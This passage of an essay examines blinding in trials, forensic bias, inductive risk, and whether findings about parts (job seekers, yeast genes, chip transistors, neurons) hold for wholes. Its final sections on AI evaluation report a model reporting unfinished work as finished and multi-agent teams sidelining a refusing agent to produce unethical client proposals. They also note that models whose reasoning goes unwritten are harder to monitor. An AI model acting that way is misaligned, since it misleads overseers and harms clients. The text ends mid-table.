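A study known as MetaBLIND reached a different result (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*). It compared blinded with unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which each combined several trials on the same question and together included 1,153 trials. For outcomes that depended on an assessor's judgement, which 397 of the trials had measured, the average ratio was 1.01, or practically no difference. The most subjective outcomes did not show more exaggeration either. Their ratio was 1.10, compared with 0.94 for the least subjective, which reverses the expected pattern, although both figures are imprecise.

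Hróbjartsson worked on both the earlier reviews and MetaBLIND, so this was not a dispute between rival groups. The main difference is in the design. The earlier reviews compared two assessors within the same trial, whereas MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which can differ in many other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest, for example, that trials in ordinary practice may be less likely to use blinding and may also get smaller benefits, because patients there don't follow their treatment as closely. Suppose a drug has an odds ratio of 0.5 in carefully controlled trials with blinded assessors, and 0.6 in ordinary practice. If unblinded assessors in ordinary practice exaggerate the benefit enough to lower the odds ratio by a sixth, they will also report 0.5, and a comparison of the two kinds of trial will show no bias. Differences between trials could also make the bias look larger than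 it is, since trials without blinding tend to have other faults that exaggerate the benefits of treatment.

MetaBLIND may also have included trials where blinding had failed or it was unclear who had been blinded. Reviewers may be more willing to combine blinded and unblinded trials when their results are similar, which would leave out the cases with the largest differences.

The two sets of results conflict less than their averages do. MetaBLIND's plausible range was 0.86 to 1.18, so a true ratio of about 0.9 would fit both it and the 2012 review. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies of blinding and found a ratio of 0.86 for comparisons of assessors within trials and 0.82 for comparisons between trials. After adjustment for other differences between the trials, the second figure became 1.04. But the adjusted figure comes from a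 single set of 397 trials, the same number as in MetaBLIND's analysis, so it probably isn't new evidence. The comparisons within trials are better evidence on whether knowledge can bias an assessor, because they come closest to changing only what the assessor knows. MetaBLIND is a good reason to doubt that the bias is large in the average trial.

In some fields blinding seems to change little. Brown, Msaouel and colleagues (2025), in *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology*, found 45 cancer trials that used a blinded central review to check whether tumours had grown or spread. Among the trials that clearly reported the result, the review supported the main conclusion in all but one. This is a fairly weak test, because two assessors can disagree about how well a drug works and still agree that it works.

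It may also matter who is observing. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that when patients knew what they were taking, the odds ratio for harm was 0.68 times that in blinded trials. It found no such gap when it compared trials only on whether the assessors were blinded.

None of these studies compares a large system with a small one. Blinding reduces what one observer knows, but it usually makes the trial bigger, because somebody else has to allocate the treatments, disguise them and keep the list of who received which.

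### Fingerprints, DNA and hidden numbers

Forensic examiners often know far more about a case than they need to. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues used the mistake in an experiment published in 2006. They had a colleague show each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match about five years earlier, and describe it as the FBI's mistaken match. The examiners were supposed to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said that the prints didn't match, one said that there wasn't enough information to decide, and one still said that they matched.

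The experiment had only five examiners, a very small sample, and no comparison group who looked at their old cases again without the story, so some of the five might have changed their minds anyway. Dror and David Charlton included such a comparison in another study the same year, in which six examiners each judged eight of their old pairs again. They changed 4 of 24 decisions when they had misleading information about the case, such as that the suspect had confessed, and 2 of 24 when they had none. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance.

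Interpreting DNA can also require judgement, especially when a sample contains DNA from several people. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 analysts the data from a real rape case, without the background. The original analysts had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded as a contributor, and they knew that another suspect had implicated him. Of the 17, only one agreed with them, twelve excluded him and four called the evidence inconclusive. Background knowledge may have influenced the original analysts, but it can't be the only source of variation, because the 17 also disagreed with one another.

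Sequential unmasking, a procedure that Dan Krane and colleagues proposed in 2008, controls the order in which an analyst learns things. The analyst first examines the sample from the crime scene and writes down which features are genuine and how many people contributed, and then sees the suspect's DNA profile. An analyst who saw the profile first could easily accept a faint signal as genuine because the profile has one in the same place. A case manager, who knows the whole investigation, decides what to pass on and when.

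Physicists protect themselves from their expectations by hiding the result until the analysis is finished. In one common method, a computer adds a secret number to the result. Suppose theory predicts 5.0, the data give 5.3, and the secret number is 1.7. The physicists see 7.0. If they correct a fault in a detector and the figure drops to 6.8, they know the correction lowered the result by 0.2, but they can't tell whether it brought the result closer to the prediction. They therefore can't stop looking for faults just because the result matches the prediction.

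The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. People outside the team secretly altered the rate of the clock on which the measurement depended, and revealed the change only when the analysis was complete. The team's first result, in 2021, seemed to conflict with accepted theory. The final result, in June 2025, was accurate to 127 parts in a billion, but by then theorists had revised their prediction and the conflict had largely gone. Hiding the true clock rate kept the physicists' hopes from influencing the measurement, but interpreting the result still depended on other people's calculations.

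### How much evidence is enough

These procedures all help someone who wants to separate observation from everything around it. Churchman had already argued against that separation in 1948, in *Theory of Experimental Inference*, and the philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its best-known form in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

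Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Let p be the probability that the batch is fine. Let F be the cost of accepting a bad batch and R the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting the batch has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is therefore better when

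p > F/(F + R).

Suppose accepting a bad batch of the drug does 99 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The inspector should then accept the drug only if p is above 0.99. If accepting bad buckles does only four times as much harm as rejecting good ones, p only has to be above 0.8. When p is 0.95 for both, the inspector should accept the buckles and reject the drug, although the evidence for each is equally strong.

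Of the twelve parts of research, the best choice in Part 10, producing results, depends on Part 12, how people will use the results. This is still true for someone who insists on the usual 5% significance test for every question, because that person has fixed the threshold without considering the consequences.

By 1962 Churchman had gone further, holding that whether an observation is accurate depends on the purposes of whoever tests it. This claim is too strong, because a thermometer that reads two degrees high does so for a cook and a chemist alike. Whether it is accurate *enough* depends on what they use it for, and the argument from inductive risk relies only on this second point.

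### Reporting probabilities instead of decisions

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.95 and let other people decide what to do. He thought scientists had to leave the decision to others because one hypothesis can have many uses. A batch of vaccine might be intended for children or for animals, and how much harm a mistake would do differs between the two, so no single decision to accept the hypothesis that the batch is safe could be right for both.

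This is a good answer to the example of the drug and the buckles, where the probability was the same and only the decision changed. Rudner had anticipated this answer, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95. Jeffrey denied this, reasonably enough, since someone can be 95% confident of rain without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence.

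Heather Douglas gave a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples was a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in which pathologists looked for tumours on slides of rats' livers. Other pathologists later examined the same slides and counted different numbers. Suppose that 10 of 50 rats clearly have tumours and 6 are borderline. The tumour rate is 32% if the pathologist counts the borderline rats and 20% if not. Counting too many tumours may lead regulators to restrict a harmless chemical, while counting too few may lead them to allow one that gives people cancer. Any probability that the scientists calculate then depends on the pathologist's choice.

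A defender of Jeffrey could say that the pathologist should report both rates. That works for one choice, and scientists should probably do it more often. But a study with ten such choices, each with two options, has 1,024 possible versions, and a regulator who received all of them would have to ask a scientist which ones to take seriously. Jeffrey's reply therefore means scientists make fewer value judgements for other people, but they still have to make some.

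Douglas allowed values to affect how much evidence scientists require, but not to count as evidence. For example, a pathologist who fears cancer may demand less evidence before calling a borderline growth a tumour, but should not call a healthy liver diseased because they favour a ban on dioxin.

### Hiding information and ignoring purposes

People who want to protect observers from a wider view often treat two claims as one. The first is that observers shouldn't have information that is irrelevant to what they are judging. The second is that they should ignore what the judgement is for. The blinding studies and the forensic experiments support the first claim, and the argument from inductive risk is an objection to the second, so someone can accept both the findings and the argument.

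With the slides of rats' livers, for example, someone who knows what the study is for can decide how to classify borderline growths before the pathologist starts, taking into account how bad each kind of mistake would be. The pathologist can then examine the slides without knowing which rats received dioxin. The study's purpose influences the rule, but hopes or fears about dioxin cannot affect the classification of one group's slides more than the other's.

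Whether information is irrelevant depends on the task. A suspect's confession has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match, but a fingerprint examiner may need to know that one of the prints came from a curved bottle, which could have distorted it. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, researchers can often blind the assessors even when they can't blind the patients, but should generally not blind the committee that monitors the data during the trial. That committee may have to stop the trial, and if 12 patients have died in one group and 4 in the other, it needs to know which group is getting the new drug.

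Someone therefore has to know enough about the whole investigation to decide what each observer should see, and in sequential unmasking this is the case manager. Shielding an observer is consistent with Churchman's view that designing a part requires an idea of the whole, because whoever decides what the observer sees needs that idea even if the observer doesn't. But it counts against a stronger view that his essay can suggest, that everyone who works on a part would do better if they knew about the whole.

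### Separating the science of risk from the politics

American regulators tried to put a similar division into practice. In the early 1980s, critics accused federal agencies of adjusting their estimates of the danger of chemicals to suit the policies they wanted. Congress asked for advice, and in 1983 the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous something is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Assessment had four steps:

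1. Find out whether the substance can cause harm.
2. Estimate how the harm increases with the dose.
3. Estimate how much of the substance people are exposed to.
4. Combine these into a description of the risk and its uncertainties.

The Red Book committee advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation, though people sometimes remember its report as a plan to separate scientists from politics. It wanted agencies to keep risk assessment and risk management distinct in their thinking and their documents. It also recognised that assessors repeatedly have to make choices that the evidence can't settle, such as whether to count benign tumours together with malignant ones. The committee recommended that agencies write general guidelines for these choices in advance, which would make it harder for an official who disliked the estimate for one chemical to change the method just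 for that chemical.

This was a sensible protection against one kind of distortion, but it didn't ensure that assessors were answering the right question. Suppose an agency estimates that polluted fish carry a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 for people who eat 10 grams a day, the national average. Some families near the river live on what they catch and eat 100 grams a day. If risk is proportional to dose, theirs is 1 in 10,000. The agency might have made the first estimate honestly, but it would still be useless for deciding whether to warn those families.

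In 1996 *Understanding Risk*, a report by another committee of the National Research Council, recommended that agencies begin with the decision they have to make and involve the people it would affect in choosing which harms to study and which assumptions to use. Analysis and discussion would then alternate, so that new findings could change the questions and lead to more analysis. With this approach, the families by the river could have told the agency how much fish they ate before anyone calculated a risk.

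The change brings back some of the danger that the Red Book tried to avoid. A company that helps to choose the questions can try to keep awkward ones off the list, and a well-funded company can attend more meetings than a family can. But a company could also influence an assessment in private, where fewer people would notice. *Science and Decisions*, which the council published in 2009, kept the distinction between assessing and managing risks but recommended that officials set out their options before the assessment starts. This combination seems right because it lets the decision influence what scientists study without allowing officials to dictate the findings.

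### Observing the observer

Churchman's 1966 paper on Hegel goes further than asking people to discuss the questions and treats outside scrutiny as part of objectivity itself. Observers can't establish their own objectivity by looking inwards. Somebody else has to be able to see both the object and how the observer responds to it. For example, when a technician writes down the colour of a strip of litmus paper, a colleague who can see both the paper and the notebook can check that each colour always produces the same word, which the technician can't do with only the notebook. Scientists make this checking possible by publishing their methods and keeping records of their work.

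The comparisons of blinded and unblinded doctors are checks of this kind. The unblinded doctors could not have discovered their bias by thinking harder about their patients. Researchers found it only by comparing their verdicts with those of blinded doctors. The researchers also took precautions against their own bias. When Hróbjartsson and colleagues judged whether differences between the assessors might have affected a trial's results, two team members at a different location did most of the judging, using copies of the reports with the relevant results blanked out.

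A second observer is much less useful if he already knows what the first decided. In the Mayfield case, two more FBI examiners confirmed the original match, and so did an expert appointed by the court. The later examiners knew respected colleagues had already identified Mayfield, so the agreement of all four was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If each examiner misses 5% of false matches, two who work independently will both miss only 0.25% of them, but two will still miss 5% if the second simply follows the first.

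Whoever checks an observer may also need checking. Churchman admitted that the second observer might be completely wrong, and noted that people find out whether Jones is an expert by asking Smith, another expert. One practical answer he considered is to trust experts whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, because checking a doctor's advice oneself would take years of training. But somebody has to estimate how often the doctor is wrong, and that estimate needs checking too.

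Popper gave a more modest answer in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought that scientists are often partial to their own ideas, and that science is objective because rivals criticise one another in public. He imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers that agree with modern science. Popper argued that this would not be science, because only Crusoe could check his work. On this view nobody has to be the final judge, as long as the critics don't all make the same mistakes and the people they criticise have to answer them.

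The Spanish police were such a critic in the Mayfield case. They told the FBI in April 2004 that the print did not match Mayfield's, but the FBI stood by its examiners and arrested him in May. He was released two weeks later, after the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

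## Whether findings about isolated parts hold in the whole

Objective evidence about a part can still mislead someone who applies it to the whole. To find out when this happens, researchers have to measure both the part and the whole and compare the results. Economists have done this with job seekers, biologists with yeast genes, and two neuroscientists with a computer chip whose design was already known.

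### Job seekers who compete for the same jobs

Most trials assume that treating one person has no effect on anyone else in the trial. Statisticians call this "no interference between units", and it is part of what Donald Rubin named the stable unit treatment value assumption. The assumption is usually safe for a blood-pressure pill, but it fails for a vaccine because vaccinated people protect their neighbours. The unvaccinated group then stays healthier than it otherwise would, and the vaccine looks less useful than it is.

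Help with finding work can have the opposite problem. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 30 vacancies, and a charity coaches 50 of the job seekers, chosen at random. If 20 of the coached people and 10 of the others find jobs, coaching will appear to double the chance of finding work, from 20% to 40%. But 30 people would have found jobs without it. Collecting more data from the same town wouldn't reveal the mistake, because coaching also changed the prospects of the comparison group. The town has to be compared with a similar one that has no coaching. If 30% of job seekers find work there, coaching raised the coached group's chance by 10 percentage points and lowered the other group's by the same amount.

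In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) made this comparison across 235 local labour markets in France. The government was paying private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months. Each client had an adviser who was supposed to meet them weekly. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per client, but it got the last 35% only if the client found a job and was still employed six months later.

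The experiment used two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible job seekers in each area who would be offered the programme at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The second chose who in each area would get an offer. If there is no interference, people without an offer should do equally well whether or not the programme is helping others in their area. The two lotteries make it possible to test this because chance determines both who gets an offer and how many of their competitors do.

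After eight months, unemployed people who were offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than unemployed people in the same areas who were not. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported this difference as the benefit. But the people who were not offered the programme were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than unemployed people in areas with no programme. The offer therefore raised recipients' chance of a long-term job by only about 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

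This figure is low partly because only 43% of the unemployed people with an offer enrolled. Crépon and colleagues estimated that enrolling raised a person's chance of a long-term job by 3.6 points, compared with areas that had no programme. If the other 57% lost 2.1 points, like everyone else without help, the average effect of an offer is

0.43 × 3.6 − 0.57 × 2.1 = 0.35 points,

which is close to the measured result. The estimate for people who enrolled assumes that they would have lost the same 2.1 points if they hadn't. Crépon and colleagues acknowledged that this might be wrong, for example if the people who enrol are also the ones who search hardest.

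The difference changes whether the programme appears to create jobs. A comparison within the same areas would have given a gain of 57 long-term jobs for every 1,000 people who enrolled, but the comparison with other areas gave 36. For every 1,000 enrolled, there were also 2,300 people in the same areas who got no help, and 48 of them missed out on a job because of the programme. The net result is a loss of 12 jobs, although the margin of error easily includes zero. By twelve months, even the gains to the people with offers had disappeared.

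### Where the displacement stops

The evidence for displacement is weaker than these totals suggest. The loss of 2.1 points was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Displacement was clear among men but not among women, a difference the economists had not expected and could not properly explain. They also could not confirm that displacement was greater in areas where more offers were made, as it should have been. Eligible graduates were only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of them who received offers from 25% to 75% extended offers to only another 9.5% of young job seekers.

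Some of the people who lost out may not have been graduates, and the survey covered only graduates. In a 2012 presentation, *Job Placement and Displacement*, the economists wondered whether they had "the right labor market". Even with two lotteries, they still had to assume no interference, but between towns instead of between job seekers in the same town. This was more plausible, since only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move to take it. In Churchman's terms, the economists had virtually separated each town instead of each person.

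Results from other studies differ on how common displacement is. An evaluation of a British programme for young unemployed people found no significant effect on those it left out, while a Danish study found hints of a large one. Economic theory allows for both results. In the standard model of unemployment, employers create more vacancies when people get better at searching, so helping some job seekers need not hurt others. Crépon and colleagues used a model in which each extra worker adds less to a firm's output than the one before, so vacancies don't rise enough to match the improved searching. It predicts the most displacement where jobs are already scarce.

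The results fit that prediction. In its summary of the experiment, the research network J-PAL reports that in the weakest labour markets, where unemployment averaged 11.0%, people without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas with no programme. In the other markets, where unemployment averaged 8.2%, Crépon and colleagues found no significant displacement.

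### Deleting yeast genes two at a time

Biologists often study a gene by deleting it and seeing what goes wrong. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and in a well-fed laboratory colony it can survive the loss of any one of about 5,000 of them. These single deletions don't show that it could survive losing all 5,000 at once. Similarly, a twin-engine airliner can fly with either engine off but not with both off.

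In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues made more than 23 million strains of yeast, each with changes to two genes, and measured how well their colonies grew. For genes that yeast can't live without, they used a version that worked badly instead of deleting the gene.

They predicted each pair's growth by multiplying the results for the two single changes. If a colony grows at 0.8 times the normal rate without gene A and 0.9 times without gene B, it should grow at

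0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

times the normal rate without either. Growth well below this is a negative interaction, which may mean that each gene was partly making up for the loss of the other. In the extreme case, which biologists call synthetic lethality, the cell survives either loss but not both. Growth well above 0.72 is a positive interaction. For example, if A and B are two steps on the same production line, losing B does little further damage once A has gone, and the colony may still grow at 0.8.

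Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones, together about 4% of the double mutants, so the prediction held for the other 96%. The share with interactions was almost the same in the subset of about 19 million double mutants that they used for most of their analysis.

This result strongly supports studying genes one at a time, but the test was easier than it sounds. Most single deletions hardly slow the growth of well-fed yeast, so for most pairs the prediction is that deleting both genes will hardly slow it either. A pair also counted as interacting only if its growth differed from the prediction by more than 0.08, so if a colony was predicted to grow at 0.72 and grew at 0.66, the prediction counted as correct. Some genes might also compensate for each other's loss only in heat or hunger, and a test in comfortable conditions would miss those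 interactions.

The result also depends on the rule for combining the parts. If two deletions each halve the growth rate, multiplying the rates predicts growth at 0.25 of normal, while adding the losses predicts no growth. A colony that grows at 0.25 would show no interaction under the first rule and a large one under the second. Similarly, the earlier function T = xy is additive only after taking logarithms. Costanzo and colleagues could predict the effects of paired deletions from those of single deletions because they had a good rule for combining them, which no experiment on a single gene could have supplied.

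A prediction that works for 96% of pairs can fail for most larger groups. Ten genes form 45 pairs, and if interactions were scattered at random, the chance that none of those pairs interact would be 0.96⁴⁵, or about 16%.

Three genes can also interact in ways that no pair of them does. In a 2018 study, Elena Kuzmin and colleagues made about 200,000 triple mutants and estimated that yeast has about 100 times as many three-gene interactions as two-gene ones. These interactions are less of a problem for single-gene studies than their number suggests, because they were usually weaker and a given trio is much less likely to interact than a given pair. There are about 2,000 times as many possible trios as pairs.

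Negative interactions tend to connect genes with related functions, and the genes that yeast can't live without have the most of them. Costanzo and colleagues used these patterns to sort genes into groups that matched known protein complexes and pathways, and those groups into larger ones that matched whole processes and compartments of the cell. The result is the kind of hierarchy Simon described. Nobody could have worked it out from the single deletions, because the interactions showed which genes belonged together.

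### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

Biologists can check a prediction about two yeast genes, but nobody has a complete description of the cell to compare with their explanation of it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording wanted a case where the right explanation was already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They used a simulation of its roughly 3,500 transistors and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviour.

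One method was to remove each transistor in turn and see whether the three games would still start, much as neurologists learn from patients with brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred were each needed for only one or two of the games. A careless researcher might conclude that some of these transistors were specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

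No transistor in the chip is specifically for *Donkey Kong*. Each transistor belongs to a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding two digits, and any game can use that circuit. The instructions for *Donkey Kong* are in the game's own memory, not in the chip. But if only *Donkey Kong* uses a particular circuit while starting up, removing a transistor from that circuit will stop *Donkey Kong* without affecting the other two games. Testing a fourth game might have changed the list of transistors that seemed specific to one game. Inferring a transistor's function from which game stops without it has the same fault as Wimsatt's "sputter suppressor".

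Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed what was on the screen, as the activity of some neurons in the visual system does. They found several that switched more often when the latest dot had a particular brightness, though none of these transistors directly controls brightness. A statistical method for finding patterns shared by many transistors did better, identifying the chip's clock and the signal that switches the memory between reading and writing. These are real features of the design, but finding them explains little about how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out.

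More data would not have helped. Jonas and Kording had better data than any neuroscientist has ever had from a brain, since they could record every transistor without error and repeat any experiment exactly.

### Is a chip a fair test?

One objection is that neuroscientists seldom destroy a single neuron and ask whether an animal can still do something as complicated as playing a video game. They damage or silence whole areas and use tasks designed to isolate one ability. Someone who could write programs for the chip might begin with one that only adds numbers, and would probably find the adding circuit fairly quickly. Jonas and Kording partly concede this, since their conclusion is about methods "used naïvely". On his page about the project, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the aim as highlighting deficiencies in what counts as understanding under such methods.

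Brains may also be organised differently from chips. Engineers understand a chip as transistors that form gates, gates that form larger units, and units that form a processor. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy, so it is hard to draw any conclusion about brains from the methods' failure on the chip. This doesn't help neuroscientists much, though, because a brain without such a hierarchy may have no distinct set of parts for their methods to find.

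People can explain the 6502 by its parts because its designers built it that way, so the study is not evidence against this kind of explanation, though it is sometimes taken as such. The experiment failed because single transistors were the wrong parts to start with, and because whether a game started was a poor test of what they do.

### Neurons with one main job

People who study artificial neural networks can also record and change every part, but they have the additional problem that training, not a designer, determines what the parts do. A neuron in such a network is a unit that combines numbers from other units and passes on a result. In 2023, Anthropic argued that neurons were not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

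Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped to find such examples, now thinks he and others misread them. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the figures depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job.

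The answer also depends on whether researchers look at what activates a neuron or at its effect on the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

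People may be unable to explain a model even if nearly every neuron in it has a clear job. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. Someone who switched these neurons off one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

The number of neurons involved is also very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions only slightly worse than those of the full model. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, which favours Cammarata, but a person trying to follow the computation has to deal with the total number rather than the share.

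Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks, whose settings are random. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. A label for a neuron is therefore better evidence if the same method doesn't find equally convincing labels in an untrained network.

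Researchers disagree about how significant these findings are. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of models by breaking them into components, but now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from outside. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions are about what is useful soon, so they don't refute Cammarata,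 whose claim is mainly about the components.

### Competition, backups and the wrong description

In both the French experiment and the yeast study, some findings about the parts held in the whole and others didn't, which helps show why. In the French experiment, the benefit of job counselling persisted where employers were hiring, but largely disappeared where one person getting a job meant that another job seeker missed out. In the yeast study, the effects of deleting single genes predicted the effect of deleting most pairs, but the predictions failed more often when the two genes had related functions.

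Studying one part alone overstates its value to the whole when parts compete for something scarce, because the study leaves out what the other parts lose. Removing a part understates its value when others can do the same work, because they make up for the loss. Researchers can test for competition by comparing groups in which different shares of the parts have changed, as Crépon and colleagues did. They can test for backups by removing parts in pairs, although testing every pair of 6,000 parts would take about 18 million experiments.

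Neither problem explains what was wrong with the finding about the chip's *Donkey Kong* transistors. The finding was true of the three games, but it described each transistor by what the chip could no longer do without it, and this changes with every new game. "This transistor helps to add two digits" is a better description because it is true whatever the chip is running. The neuron that pushes a model towards "John" is also described by what it does. To explain the whole model this way, researchers would still have to show that hundreds of thousands of such descriptions together predict what it will write.

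## Whether checking the pieces of an AI system adds up to checking the whole

Decomposed evaluation means judging a system by testing its parts one at a time. Developers often test a model by itself and infer how products built on it will behave, but even a complete description of the model's neurons would leave out the instructions, tools and people around it. Some researchers also want to use decomposed oversight, which means dividing the work of checking an AI's answer among several people or models who each see only a piece of it, when the answer is too long or difficult for any single checker.

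### Whether safety belongs to the model

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where people will use it. Suppose someone asks a model for an email that reminds a colleague of a deadline and tells him to open the attachment. The email is ordinary office work if the attachment is a timetable, but phishing if it is malware. The model receives the same request either way, so it can't refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email.

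Leveson made a similar argument about valves, and it is convincing wherever the harm depends on facts the model doesn't have access to. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument weaker for other failures. A short reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, sensibly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. For example, if a model tends to report unfinished work as finished, it will probably do so in many products, and its developer is in the best position to fix it.

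Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the general problem as an equation,

B = f(M, S, C),

where B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M is the model, S is the software around it (its instructions, memory and tools, often called scaffolding) and C is the context in which people use it. Testing M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. For example, two hospitals might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The hospitals will get different answers from identical models.

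Developers could still test the scaffolding separately if it had the same effect on every model. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared four kinds of scaffolding on three models, using 180 transcripts. One set of instructions, designed to help users check the model's answers, raised one model's score on that measure to the top and did not change another's. As with the earlier function T = xy, a developer might be able to choose the best instructions without knowing the model, but would not be able to predict how much they would help.

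In commercial products, too, a model's behavior depends on the system around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that run the same model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, the safety instructions on its website claude.ai improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output also changes with the interface and with whether it can search the web.

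### Why developers test models anyway

Tests of a model alone are easier to repeat than tests of a product whose users, tools and instructions keep changing. They also allow fair comparisons, because two models can answer the same questions. If a product starts behaving badly after an update to both its model and its instructions, testing the old and new models under the same conditions can show whether the new model is the cause.

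A developer also can't test every product that will use its model. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, three safety researchers at the University of York, call work on general-purpose models "upstream" safety. They contrast it with the "downstream" approach of traditional engineers, who would assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Upstream work has to happen before anyone knows what the downstream uses will be.

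Model tests are also better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out. If a model without safeguards can explain how to make a weapon, some product built on it could probably do so too. But a model that fails the test might still succeed with better tools or instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world, and mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

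### When one agent becomes a team

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as writing files or sending messages. Companies increasingly use several agents together, which makes it possible to test whether one agent's good behaviour carries over to a team.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents were consultants writing proposals for clients, some of whom wanted something unethical. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that were better for business, but single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap came from refusals, and without them it was 2.27 points. If one member of a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Testing that agent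 alone would correctly show that it refused, but the client would still get the proposal.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The other task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation, although the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

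In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager divided it among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than single agents. For the medical task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the news task, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
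|---|---|---|
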